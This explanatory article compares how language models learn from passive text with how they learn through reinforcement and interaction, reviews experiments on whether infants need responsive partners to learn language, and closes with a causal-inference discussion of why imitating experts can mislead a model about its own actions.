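# Does learning through interaction instead of passive text change what AI systems come to understand?

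## What is the difference between learning by interaction and learning from text?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text from a very large, fixed collection of web pages, books and code. This is passive learning, because the model's actions have no influence on the data. In learning by interaction, what the learner receives next depends on what it does. This happens later in training, when the model produces its own text and developers adjust it according to what comes back, which may be a score, a person's reply or the output of a program. Children learn to talk among people who respond to them, and researchers disagree about how much the lack of any response limits a model that learns from text.

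### How a language model learns

Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

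$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. Training shifts the parameters a little at a time so that the actual next tokens become more probable.

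The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then went on to write about the governor of Florida, gambling legislation and the calendar for 2009. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns such a model into one that answers questions. The loss is the same, but the training texts are now questions paired with good answers, and only the answer tokens count towards the loss. OpenAI used about 10,000 examples for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, was trained on about a million, mostly written by other models.

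Reinforcement learning (RL) changes where the text comes from. The model writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, something scores the answer with a reward $R(x,y)$, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is the expected reward over the model's own outputs:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x,y)]$$

Here $D$ is a set of prompts. Researchers call the answers on-policy data because the current model generates them. Many versions also subtract a penalty that grows as the model's answer probabilities move further from their values before RL, though developers often omit it when training models to reason.

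For a mathematics problem, a program can check the answer and supply the reward, but no program can check whether a reply is tactful. For qualities like tact, developers train on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they would prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. A model can also interact by using tools. Its output includes a command, such as a search query or a piece of code. Software runs the command and adds the result to the text that the model reads before it continues.

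### One question, two answers

Suppose a model is asked "What is 17 × 24?" and correctly answers 408 one time in five, and answers 398 the rest of the time.

A prediction update needs a text in which the right answer appears. The model does not have to answer at all: training simply raises the probability of 408 after that question. A reward update needs no such text, only a checker that recognises 408. But the model has to produce an answer first. If it produces 408, it receives a reward of 1, and training raises the probability of 408 just as the prediction update would. If it produces 398, it receives 0, and the simplest RL algorithm changes nothing. Averaged over many attempts, the direction and size of the change are

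$$\nabla J = p(408)\,\nabla \log p(408)$$

which is the prediction update multiplied by the probability that the model already gives to the right answer. At one in five, the push is a fifth as strong. At one in a million it all but vanishes, and in practice the model never hits on 408 during training, so there is nothing to reward. (Practical algorithms subtract an average reward, which makes 398 actively less likely, but the average push stays the same.)

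In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for producing one particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which initially had about a 3.5% chance of producing it, made no progress for about 40 training steps and then learned it. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. The obstacle was the all-or-nothing reward. When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for text closer to the quotation, reinforcement learning could teach it even to models that had almost no chance of producing it at first.

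The penalty for drifting sets a further limit. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, work out where RL ends up if it optimises reward and penalty perfectly. For two answers $a$ and $b$, with $p_0$ for the probabilities before RL, $q$ for those after it and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty,

$$\frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

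With $\beta = 0.5$, the exponential is about 7.4. The odds of 408 against 398 rise from 1:4 to about 1.85:1, so the model is right 65% of the time. If it had started out right one time in a thousand, it would end below 1%. SFT on enough correct examples could bring its accuracy close to 100% from either starting point.

A reward carries much less information than an example. The Gureckis Lab, in its introduction to reinforcement learning, compares a reward to a grade, from which a student cannot work out how to answer the question. Barto explains that a learner that receives only evaluations has to try alternatives and compare the results. But with reinforcement learning, nobody needs to be able to write the right answer, as long as something can recognise it.

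### Three ingredients of interaction

The word "interaction" covers three different things. First, the learner's actions select its data. A reader who chooses which encyclopedia page to open interacts only in this sense, because the page is the same whoever opens it. Second, the response depends on the action, as when a dropped cup breaks or a listener frowns at an unclear sentence. When the response comes from a partner, psychologists use the term "contingency" to mean that its timing and content depend on what the learner just did. Third, the response may include an evaluation, which makes up almost all of an exam mark but is absent when a cup breaks.

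| Kind of training | Do the learner's actions select its data? | Does the response depend on the action? | Does the response carry an evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | No | No response | No |
| SFT on examples by others | No | No response | No |
| RL on text problems | In part: its own answers, to fixed questions | Only the score does | Yes |
| Dialogue | In part: each turn shapes the next | Yes | Only if someone rates it |
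| Tool use | Yes | Yes | Only if a task score comes with it |

RL on text problems involves the least interaction with an environment. A thermostat that learns when to heat, one of Lambert's examples of ordinary RL, changes the temperature it will measure next. By contrast, in the usual setup for language models, the answer has no effect on the next prompt, and the model receives only a number in return. RL on human preferences belongs in the same row of the table, because the score comes from a model of people's past judgments and nobody replies. Dialogue and tool use provide much richer responses, but those responses change the model's parameters only if developers later train on them.

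These rows describe typical cases, and developers mix them. To build the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, its developers sampled answers from a version already trained with RL, filtered them, and used the resulting set of about 800,000 examples for ordinary SFT. The model was trained to predict this text, but much of it came from the model's own attempts and had passed an evaluation. Li and Liu conclude that the labels "SFT" and "RL" do not settle what a model can gain from training. That also depends on where the candidate answers came from and what information was used to select them.

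### The yoked control

An active learner usually gets different, and often more useful, data than a passive one, so simply comparing the two does little to show whether the data or the learner's influence over it matters. Experimenters can remove the difference in data with a yoked control, a second learner that receives the same experience as the active learner but has no influence on it.

In a classic experiment published in 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein reared kittens in the dark and placed them in pairs in a lit carousel, where one kitten walked and its movements carried the other along. Both kittens saw much the same things. In later tests, the active kittens used sight to place their paws and avoided an apparent drop, but the passive kittens failed these tests.

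Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built the same arrangement from two neural networks. The active network played Atari video games, while the passive one never played during training but learned from the same records of play and rewards, in the same order and by the same rule. Across 57 games, the passive network generally failed to learn adequately from data that had been enough for the active one. Even when the passive network started as an exact copy of a well-trained player and learned from that player's continued play, its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games.

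Their explanation is that a good player rarely makes bad moves, so the record contains little about them. The passive network has to guess what those moves are worth and sometimes guesses too high. An active player would try the overrated move and learn that it was worse than expected. Letting the passive network generate 10–20% of its own training data shrank the gap considerably, and letting it generate half closed the gap.

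This result may not apply to language models, because Ostrovski and colleagues' networks learned to estimate the value of moves, whereas pretraining teaches a model to imitate. When the researchers had the passive network copy the active network's outputs directly, most of the gap disappeared, probably because those outputs include estimates for moves the active player did not make.

The Atari design isolates control over the data, because both networks receive the same consequences and rewards. An experimenter can test contingency by playing a learner the responses that a partner gave to somebody else. They can test evaluation by leaving the model's outputs unchanged and replacing the scores with random numbers, as Clay and colleagues did in another of their experiments.

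### What "understand" can mean

Whether interaction changes what a model understands depends on which of four things "understand" means. It may mean what the model can do, such as solve a problem or repair a program. It may mean what the model represents, which is the information its internal activity carries and uses. It may mean grounding, which covers what the model's words are about and whether the model and its conversation partner check that they mean the same thing. Or it may mean what the model pursues when it acts, such as a user's aim or a high score from a grader.

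Training can change one of these without changing the others. Llama 3.1 405B Base already had the fact about the president in 2006. Tülu 3 405B, which developers made by training that model further, behaves quite differently and states the fact in two tidy sentences. Similarly, a model might learn to give answers its grader rates highly without learning anything new about the subject, or learn to solve more problems without its words becoming better connected to the world.

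### Two opposed claims

Silver and Sutton (2025) make the case for learning by interaction in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They argue that imitation can reproduce human competence but is unlikely to exceed it on many important topics, because new theorems and discoveries are by definition missing from human data. High-quality human data is also running out. They argue that data an agent generates by acting doesn't have these limits, because it improves as the agent does. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for proving theorems, which started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks them.

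They think the kind of reward matters as much as acting does. An expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it can reward only what experts already appreciate, while a person who eats the cake can report how it turned out. In their thought experiment, an agent that learned from the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and only contact with the world could have corrected it. Without that contact, they write, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

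Silver and Sutton do not reject human data or prediction outright. AlphaProof began from human proofs, and they note in a footnote that a dog learns entirely from experience even though people are part of that experience. In *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, Sutton counts learning to predict one's own sensations as learning from experience, but excludes learning from specially prepared examples. The weakness in the argument is that its best evidence comes from formal proof and games, where a program can score every result exactly. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier RL systems never moved from such closed problems to open-ended ones. They propose rewards that are built from measurements such as heart rate or exam results and corrected by users over time, but they present this only as a sketch.

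The opposing view is that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and abilities, and later training brings them out. *LIMA*, which Lambert quotes, states that "A model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". Lambert describes a version that gives later training more credit, the elicitation theory, and compares the base model to the chassis of a racing car, around which a team can find a great deal of speed in one season. OLMoE, a small open model, rose from 35 to 48 on an average of popular benchmarks when its developers changed little besides the later training. DeepSeek-R1 also fits this view, since its RL stage took about 5% as much computing time as pretraining its base model. Yet Lambert rejects the LIMA claim and expects even the elicitation theory to hold only for light later training, now that the leading developers spend far more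 on RL.

A higher benchmark score isn't enough to tell whether training made an existing ability more reliable (elicitation) or added one that the base model lacked (expansion). It is also hard to define what a base model "lacks", since it gives almost any string of tokens some tiny probability. Li and Liu therefore ask what a model can produce in practice within a limited number of attempts, which can be measured. Much of the current argument is about what happens when the base model gets hundreds of tries at the same problem.

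## Do children need someone who responds to them to learn language?

A responsive partner often helps children learn language. Psychologists have tested this by giving infants the same speech live and on video, by varying how well adults time their replies, and by replacing the adult with an animated figure. But a live person also provides company, eye contact and objects in the same room, and the experiments differ in how well they separate these from responsiveness. Children in some communities learn words even though adults rarely speak to them.

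In *Where language meets attention*, Masek, McMillan and colleagues (2021) link the benefit of contingent replies to attention. If a toddler points at a dog and her father at once says "Yes, a dog", she hears the word while she is still looking at the dog. "Time for lunch" would be prompt but unrelated, and a remark about the dog five minutes later would come too late.

### Live and recorded speech

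Young infants can tell apart the speech sounds of every language. Between about 6 and 12 months, they become much worse at hearing differences that their own language does not use. *Foreign-language experience in infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003) tested whether a few hours of a foreign language could reverse this decline, and whether it mattered if the speaker was in the room.

They recruited 32 infants from English-speaking homes, aged just over nine months, and randomly assigned them to sessions in Mandarin or English. Each infant was due to attend twelve 25-minute sessions over four weeks, about five hours in all. A native speaker read from children's books and played with toys while one to three infants sat on a blanket about three feet away. The speaker made frequent eye contact and used the infants' names.

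For the test, Kuhl and colleagues played one Mandarin syllable over and over and sometimes switched to another with a slightly different consonant, a difference that English-speaking adults find hard to hear. Infants who turned their heads at the switch saw a mechanical toy. Guessing would give a score of 50%. Among the 21 infants who finished, the Mandarin group averaged 65.7% and the English group 56.7%. After five hours of Mandarin, the American infants scored about as well as infants in Taiwan who had heard it all their lives.

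In a second experiment, another 32 infants received the Mandarin sessions on DVD, half with picture and sound and half with sound alone. The speakers and materials were the same as in the live sessions. The 28 infants who finished did no better than the English group, although they had heard about 50,000 Mandarin syllables, compared with about 33,000 for the live group.

The DVD removed the speaker's physical presence as well as the speaker's responses, although Kuhl and colleagues wrote that the comparison held "all other factors constant". Attention also differed. An observer rated it on a five-point scale, giving the live Mandarin group 3.5, the video group 2.8 and the sound-only group 1.5. The DVD was not a yoked control either, because it was produced in a studio and not recorded during another infant's session. Attention alone doesn't neatly explain the result, because the video group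 attended far more than the sound-only group and learned no more, though both groups may have attended too little to learn.

Kuhl and colleagues offer a broader explanation than contingency. They suggest that a live person attracts the infant's attention, motivates the infant, and shows what the words are about by looking at a toy or picture. They also mention young songbirds, which often fail to learn a song from a recording but learn it when they can press a key to play it. The key gives the bird some control over the recording and a reason to attend to it, even without a partner.

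Later work from Kuhl's institute gives some support to the part about looking. Neuroscience News' *Social Skills Linked to Second Language Learning in Infants* describes a study in which babies about ten months old had live sessions with a foreign-language tutor. The babies who more often shifted their gaze between the tutor's eyes and the toy the tutor was looking at showed a stronger brain response that indicates language learning. All the babies had a live tutor, so this correlation may reflect differences between them that would have shown up in any setting.

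In 2018 Kuhl, Sarah Roseberry Lytle and Adrian Garcia-Sierra tested video again, this time on a touch screen that infants used either alone or beside another infant. UConn Today's *Infants Are More Likely to Learn When With a Peer* (2018) reports that the infants who watched in pairs showed the more advanced pattern of brain response. The researchers argue that company raises arousal, which helps learning. The person on the video responded to nobody in either group, so her responsiveness cannot account for the difference. The other baby could respond, but could not teach Mandarin. The study therefore suggests that some of the advantage of live speech in the 2003 study may have come from having company.

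### Replies to babbling

The experiment that comes closest to isolating the effect of timing is Goldstein and Schwade (2008), *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning*. Some mothers of infants aged nine and a half months were asked to speak in response to their infant's babbling, and others to speak at times unrelated to it. Infants whose mothers spoke in response quickly changed their babbling to include sound patterns from their mothers' speech. The other infants did not, even though their mothers were also in the room talking to them.

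The infants picked up the form of their mothers' speech rather than copying its particular sounds. An infant who kept hearing "ba", for instance, might begin to produce other syllables made of a consonant and a vowel. A mother's reply is presumably pleasant, and that reward might lead an infant to babble more, but it would not show the infant which new pattern to adopt. The reply also contained an example of the pattern, which makes it a much richer signal than the single number a language model receives in reinforcement learning. Researchers have tried to give small language models something similar with simulated caregivers.

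Even here, attention could explain the result. An infant who has just made a noise may be listening for what happens next, and so may take in an immediate reply better than a badly timed one. The study also measured only a quick change in babbling, so it doesn't show how much such replies add to language over months.

Infants can vocalise more when a partner responds to their sounds, even if that partner isn't human. In *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption* (2026), a non-human agent imitated young infants' sounds, and within three minutes they were vocalising steadily more often. When the imitation stopped, there was no conclusive evidence that they tried to bring it back. The infants were sensitive to the agent's responses, but the increase in vocalising doesn't show that they learned a sound.

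### Words from a person on a screen

Video chat lets researchers study a partner's responsiveness separately from their physical presence. In *Blicking through video chats*, Roseberry (2011) taught made-up verbs to 36 children aged 24 to 30 months, either in person, over video chat or with a recording. Roseberry published the experiment with Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff in 2014. The recording was a yoked control. It showed the experimenter in a video chat with a different child, so the teacher and the screen were the same as in the live chat, but the responses were meant for the other child.

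*Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* describes how the experimenter first played with the children in the two responsive groups, in person or over video chat, and called them by name. Then she performed an action, such as turning a toy, while using a new verb in a full sentence ("I'm meeping this toy"). After the children were taught four such verbs, they saw two film clips side by side, one of which showed the action, and heard a voice ask where the meeping was. The children who had used video chat learned the verbs as well as those who had met the experimenter in person, and far better than those who had watched a recording. In the responsive groups, children who looked more at the experimenter's eyes learned more.

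This is much better evidence for contingency than the Mandarin experiment, because both the video-chat group and the recording group were taught through a screen. But the recording differed from the video chat in several ways. The responses were mistimed, they were reactions to another child's behaviour, and they didn't include the child's own name or warm-up game. With only about 12 children in each group, the experiment could not show which of these differences mattered.

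In *Let's Chat*, Troseth, Strouse and colleagues (2018) varied presence and responsiveness separately in a larger experiment. They assigned 176 toddlers, aged about 24 or 30 months, to a speaker who was either in the room or on a screen, and either responsive or unresponsive. The responsive speaker used the child's name and paused if the child became distracted. The unresponsive speaker smiled and talked on schedule whatever the child did, even when sitting across the table.

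The speaker put one unfamiliar object in an opaque bucket and another in a transparent bin. She looked into one of the containers, said "Here's a modi!" and used the word three more times. If she looked into the bucket, the child had to work out that "modi" meant the hidden object, not the visible one. Another experimenter, who did not know the right answer, then asked for the modi four times, twice with the original objects and twice with copies in another colour. Guessing would give an average score of 2 out of 4.

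| Average number correct out of 4 | In the room, responsive | In the room, unresponsive | On screen, responsive | On screen, unresponsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 2.64 | 1.95 | 2.23 | 2.18 |
| 30 months | 3.09 | 2.95 | 2.55 | 2.00 |

The older children learned from a speaker in the room whether or not she responded to them, and showed no reliable learning from either kind of video. Her presence made a significant difference to their learning, but her responsiveness did not. The younger children scored reliably above chance only when the speaker was both present and responsive. However, the differences between their four groups were not statistically significant, so the results do not establish that younger toddlers need both.

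Looking time does not explain these results. The younger children watched about 96% of the demonstrations on screen and between 82% and 88% of the live ones, and children who watched more did not choose correctly more often at either age. Looking at the teacher is evidently not enough for children to learn.

Video chat may have worked for Roseberry and not for Troseth and colleagues because Roseberry's task was easier. The children in her study heard each new word 12 times, saw the action it named and took the test on a screen, while those in the modi experiment had to connect a word from the screen with a solid object in front of them. Roseberry's warm-up may also have helped. In earlier work by Troseth's group, 24-month-olds used what a person on screen told them to find a hidden toy, but only after five minutes of games and conversation with that person over a live link.

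Troseth and colleagues suspect that toddlers need a reason to think the information applies to them. The experiment took place before internet video chat became common, and 92% of the children watched television every week, so they were used to people on screens not responding to them. Responding to the child is one way to overcome that expectation. Another may be for a parent to connect what's on the screen to the child's surroundings. In a study with the same word-learning task, more children learned the word when a parent pointed out that the objects on television were the same as those in the room.

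By preschool age, children can learn as much from a reader who only seems to respond to them as from one who does. *Preschoolers Benefit Equally From Video Chat, Pseudo-Contingent Video, and Live Book Reading* compared a live reader, a reader on video chat and a recording made to seem responsive, and children gained equally from all three. Characters in programmes such as *Blue's Clues* also seem responsive when they ask a question and wait for an answer.

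### Teachers that are not people

Software can make a teacher's responses depend on exactly where an infant looks, so it can test the effect of contingency more cleanly than an adult following a script. In *Communicative cues in the absence of a human interaction partner* (Tsuji, Jincho and colleagues, 2020), an animated character taught new words to 36 Japanese infants aged 12 months. In one version, the character responded to the infant's gaze and indicated the object it named. In the comparison version, it did neither. Infants looked more at the correct object after the responsive version, so the teacher does not have to be human. But because the responsive character also indicated the object, either the contingency or the indication might have helped.

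*Toddler word learning from contingent screens with and without human presence* (Tsuji, Fievet and Cristia, 2020) reports a different result with 16-month-olds. All three teachers were contingent: an experimenter in the room, the same experimenter on video chat, and a virtual character. To keep the conditions alike, the experimenter on video chat could see only where the toddler was looking, as measured by an eye tracker. Only the toddlers with a teacher in the room scored above chance. The virtual-character group did significantly worse than the in-person group, and the video-chat group scored in between. The researchers concluded that contingency is "not sufficient".

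The infants in the two studies differed in age and country. IRCN Babylab, the laboratory that Tsuji works with, mentions age and culture as possible reasons for the conflict in *Can young children learn about language from on-screen teachers?*, but says it does not yet know which is right. One-year-olds may be less particular than toddlers about who counts as a teacher, but that is a guess.

The strictest test removed nearly every social feature except contingency. In *Temporal Contingency Augments Attention to a Referent in a Word Learning Task* (2019), Tsuji, Mazuka and Swingley used two animated shapes without faces as teachers. One jumped and beeped when the toddler looked at it, and turned in the direction the toddler looked. The other repeated movements that an earlier toddler's gaze had set off. This is a full yoked control, since both shapes moved the same amount but only one responded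 to the toddler watching. Each of the 40 toddlers, aged 14 to 17 months, saw both shapes. Another 34 took part but did not provide enough usable data.

After this introduction, each shape turned towards one of two unfamiliar objects and named it. The toddlers followed the turn equally well for both shapes. In the test, they looked at the named object whichever word they heard, even one they had never heard before, so they had learned that the object was important but not what it was called. When the word was new, they looked at that object more if the contingent shape had named it. This fits the idea that contingency directs attention, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

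Such experiments are still rare. According to *The Role of Talking Faces in Infant Language Learning*, a 2023 review, the talking face almost never adapts to the infant in most screen-based research. Letting infants choose what they see seems to be no substitute for a partner. In *No Evidence for Curiosity‐Driven Information Selection Advantage in Infants’ Novel Word Learning* (2025), infants used their gaze to select what to learn about and when, but this gave them no advantage in learning new words.

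### Infants who are rarely spoken to

If infants needed speech that responds to them to learn words, those who receive little of it should know few words. Foushee and Srinivasan (2024), in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, tested this in a Tseltal Maya community in Chiapas, southern Mexico. Mothers there carry infants on their backs for most of the day. They seldom name things for them or answer their babbling, and much of what they say to them is like "don't cry" or "go to sleep". An earlier study estimated that Tseltal children under three heard 3.63 minutes an hour of speech directed to them and 21 minutes directed to others. Estimates of speech directed to children in the United States and Canada are at least three times as high.

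Foushee and Srinivasan measured where infants looked, because asking a one-year-old to point at pictures works badly where adults don't normally quiz children. Each infant saw two pictures, such as a baby and an ear of corn, while the mother repeated a prompt she heard through headphones. The prompt named the baby on one trial and the corn on another. Suppose an infant spends 60% of the time looking at the baby when the word is "baby" and 48% when the word is "corn". The difference of 12 percentage points suggests the infant knows something about the words. Comparing looks at the same picture cancels out any general preference for pictures of babies.

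In a test of common nouns, 21 infants with an average age of about 11 months had a mean score of 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.18). Seventeen of the infants scored above zero, as did all eight word pairs. If infants knew none of the words and each was equally likely to score above or below zero, 17 or more of the 21 would score above zero about four times in a thousand. For comparison, Foushee and Srinivasan cite scores from the same kind of test, which Elika Bergelson and Daniel Swingley gave to infants in the United States.

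| Age | Infants in the United States | Tseltal infants |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 9 months | 0.074 | 0.04 |
| 10 to 13 months | 0.055 | 0.13 |
| 14 to 16 months | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Each age band has an average of seven Tseltal infants, so the differences between the columns mean very little. The sample is large enough to show that the infants knew some common words, but too small to show that they knew as many as infants elsewhere or learned them as quickly. Foushee and Srinivasan say that they did not set out to make that comparison.

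Tseltal infants could still have learned the nouns from the little speech that is directed to them. If an infant is awake for ten hours a day, 3.63 minutes an hour adds up to about 18 hours of directed speech a month, more than three times what the infants in the Mandarin experiment heard in total.

The second experiment was designed to rule out this possibility. Tseltal adults greet each other with honorific terms that depend on the speakers' sex, relative age and sometimes family relation. The system has no form for greeting an infant, so infants can learn these terms only by overhearing them. Foushee and Srinivasan gave infants the same looking test with pairs of honorifics and found that they knew these too. This is the best evidence that infants can begin to learn words from speech that is not addressed to them and does not depend on what they do.

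This does not show that infants can learn words from any overheard speech. The greetings are frequent and loud, and adults say the key term with a distinctive melody, much as adults elsewhere exaggerate their speech to babies. The infant on its mother's back has what Foushee and Srinivasan call a "front-row seat". These features may partly make up for the lack of contingent responses by making a word stand out when the infant can see the person it applies to. Because the infant sees the scene as well as hearing the words, its situation is much closer to that of a model trained on recordings from a child's head camera than to that of a model trained on text.

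Some evidence suggests that children learn less from overhearing speech than from being spoken to. Toddlers in a Yucatec Maya village heard 55 utterances an hour directed to them, while toddlers in Chicago heard 605. When researchers have compared children's later vocabularies, the amount of directed speech has predicted growth, but the amount of speech the children could have overheard has not. This comparison may be unfair, because children ignore much of the speech within earshot, while an adult who speaks to a child has usually made sure that the child is listening.

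### How much everyday talk matters

Laboratory experiments compare extremes, such as a responsive teacher and no teacher, but most families differ by much less. In 1995 Betty Hart and Todd Risley reported, from a study of 42 families, that differences in caregivers' speech predicted over half of the variation in children's vocabulary at age three (R² = 0.53). Their book did much to persuade governments and charities that parents should talk more to young children.

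*How strong is the relationship between caregiver speech and language development?* (Coffey and Snedeker, 2025) combined 71 studies with 4,760 participants and found a far weaker relationship. Caregiver speech accounted for 4% to 7% of the variation in children's language, depending on the measure. The results did not detectably differ whether researchers counted utterances, total words or different words, or measured average utterance length. There was some sign that studies with weak results had gone unpublished, which would make these figures slightly too high.

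Coffey and Snedeker left out studies that measured only responsiveness, so their result concerns how much caregivers say and how varied or complex it is. They describe an earlier meta-analysis, by Wang and colleagues in 2020, of 17 studies in which children wore small recording devices. The number of adult words accounted for 4% of the variation in language outcomes, and the number of conversational turns for 9%. The second figure is equivalent to a correlation of 0.3, which means that a child in the top half for conversational turns has about a 60% chance of being in the top half for language, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

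The higher figure for turns may not show that contingency matters, because a turn requires the child to say something. Children who talk more will have more turns whatever their parents do, and the number of the child's own vocalisations also accounted for 9%. Talkative parents may also pass on genes that affect their children's language. But a small R² does not show that interaction is unimportant. If nearly every child in these samples had enough of it, the remaining differences in interaction would explain little of the variation in language, just as differences in diet explain little of the variation in height where everyone has enough to eat.

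Randomised trials avoid these problems because chance decides which caregivers receive training. *From behavioral synchrony to language and beyond* describes a programme in which McGillion and colleagues taught caregivers of one-year-olds to notice what interested the child and talk about it. In families of lower socioeconomic status, children whose caregivers had the training gained vocabulary faster. In another trial, a caregiver programme increased infants' early communication. But a 2026 review of programmes for children at risk found an average effect on expressive language (what children say) of only 0.111 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. An effect of that size would move an average child from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. Training can work only as far as caregivers change what they do at home, so responsiveness itself may have a larger effect than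 the programmes do.

### A requirement, an aid or one route among several

The evidence does not suggest that children generally need someone who responds to them to learn language. Tseltal infants recognised greetings that nobody had ever addressed to them, and 30-month-olds learned a new word from a woman who took no notice of them. Responsiveness is also not sufficient, since toddlers failed to learn from responsive people on screens and from a responsive virtual character. The best-supported view is that responsiveness is one of several things that can help children learn language. It helps a child hear the right word at the right moment, and it draws the child's attention by giving them a reason to think the word matters. A loud greeting, a parent's comment or the presence of another person can sometimes do the same.

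In these experiments, adults supplied words, looked at objects and answered babbling, but they didn't teach children by telling them whether they were right. The experiments mostly concern one of the three ingredients of interaction, a response that depends on the child's action. They offer little support for the idea that children need evaluation to learn language.

The evidence that infants need a live person to learn speech sounds is fairly strong, at least when they have only a few hours with a foreign language. The Mandarin experiment doesn't show whether that person has to respond, because it had no group with a live speaker who ignored the infants. Tseltal infants hear little speech directed at them, but they must be able to tell many of their language's sounds apart, because they recognise its words. Responses have a clearer role in learning to produce sounds, since infants changed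 their babbling when replies were well timed but not when they were badly timed.

How much a responsive partner helps children learn words depends heavily on the child's age and the difficulty of the task. Responsiveness helps most when a toddler has to learn from an unfamiliar medium, and much less when the teacher is in the room or the child is older. Most of this research tests whether a child can link a new word to an object or action shortly after hearing it, which is only the beginning of knowing what the word means.

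The evidence is thinnest for grammar, since none of these experiments taught children a grammatical rule. Kuhl and colleagues cite a review which found that children can learn individual words from television but not grammar. Television doesn't respond to the child, but it also lacks everything else that comes with living among speakers, so the missing responses may not be the cause. However, anthropologists report that children reach the basic milestones of language at similar ages in communities that differ greatly in how much adults talk to them. If learning grammar depended heavily on how much adults talk to a child, those ages should vary far more than they do.

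## What can a learner find out by acting that it cannot find out by watching?

Tseltal infants can learn which greeting adults use for whom by being present when adults greet each other. Watching is less reliable when a learner needs to know what an action causes, because people usually have reasons for what they do, and those reasons can also affect the outcome. A learner that acts can choose its actions independently of those reasons. It also sees what happens after its own mistakes, which a record of someone else's actions may never include.

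### Seeing and doing

Suppose a hospital has 200 patients, half with a mild form of a disease and half with a severe form. Its doctors give a drug mostly to the severe cases.

| | Mild cases who recover | Severe cases who recover | All who recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the drug | 18 of 20 (90%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 58 of 100 (58%) |
| Without the drug | 64 of 80 (80%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

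The drug raises the chance of recovery by ten percentage points in both mild and severe cases. But someone who sees only who took it and who recovered will conclude that it does harm, because the doctors gave it mostly to patients with severe cases, who were less likely to recover anyway. Severity is a confounder, which means it influences both the treatment and the outcome.

The probability of recovery $y$ among patients who happened to take the drug $x$ is $P(y \mid x)$. The probability of recovery if someone intervenes and gives the drug regardless of the patient's condition is $P(y \mid \mathrm{do}(x))$. With $z$ for severity,

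$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z \mid x)$$

$$P(y \mid \mathrm{do}(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

The formulas differ only in how they weight the two groups. The observational formula uses the mix among patients who took the drug, 20% mild and 80% severe, which gives 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 58%. The interventional formula uses the mix in the whole hospital, 50% mild and 50% severe, which gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%. The same calculation without the drug gives 60%.

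The main advantage of acting is that a doctor who decided each patient's treatment by coin toss would see roughly 70% against 60% directly, without measuring severity or even suspecting that it mattered. But acting isn't enough by itself, because a doctor who keeps choosing the sickest patients only adds to the misleading record. It isn't always necessary either, since a watcher can calculate the right figures if the records include severity, or read the results of a trial that somebody else randomised. Many texts report such trials, and a model might even learn strategies for discovering causes from them.

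### When a model takes its own choice as evidence

A model trained to imitate experts can make the hospital watcher's mistake about its own actions. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain this using an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. In these records a prize follows every choice, so the model is right to predict that the expert will find a prize in whichever box the expert opens.

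Now the model has to choose. It has no information about the boxes, so it picks one at random and has a 50% chance of the prize. But its own choice now stands where the expert's choice used to be, and the model predicts a prize with certainty. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. With $a$ for the box chosen and $\theta$ for the box with the prize,

$$P(\theta = a \mid a) = 1, \qquad P(\theta = a \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

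The fix is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. What happens after an action still counts as evidence about the world, but the model's choice of that action does not.

The mistake can grow with repetition. In another of their examples, an expert plays five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the other four pay out 25% of the time. The expert plays the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose a model imitating this expert plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should count three to one against machine 3 being the best. But if the model treats its own choice as an expert's choice, the choice counts six to one in favour, so the odds that machine 3 is the best double after a loss. In three runs of twenty rounds, a model that made this mistake settled on the wrong machine twice. A model that treated its choices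 as interventions was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three.

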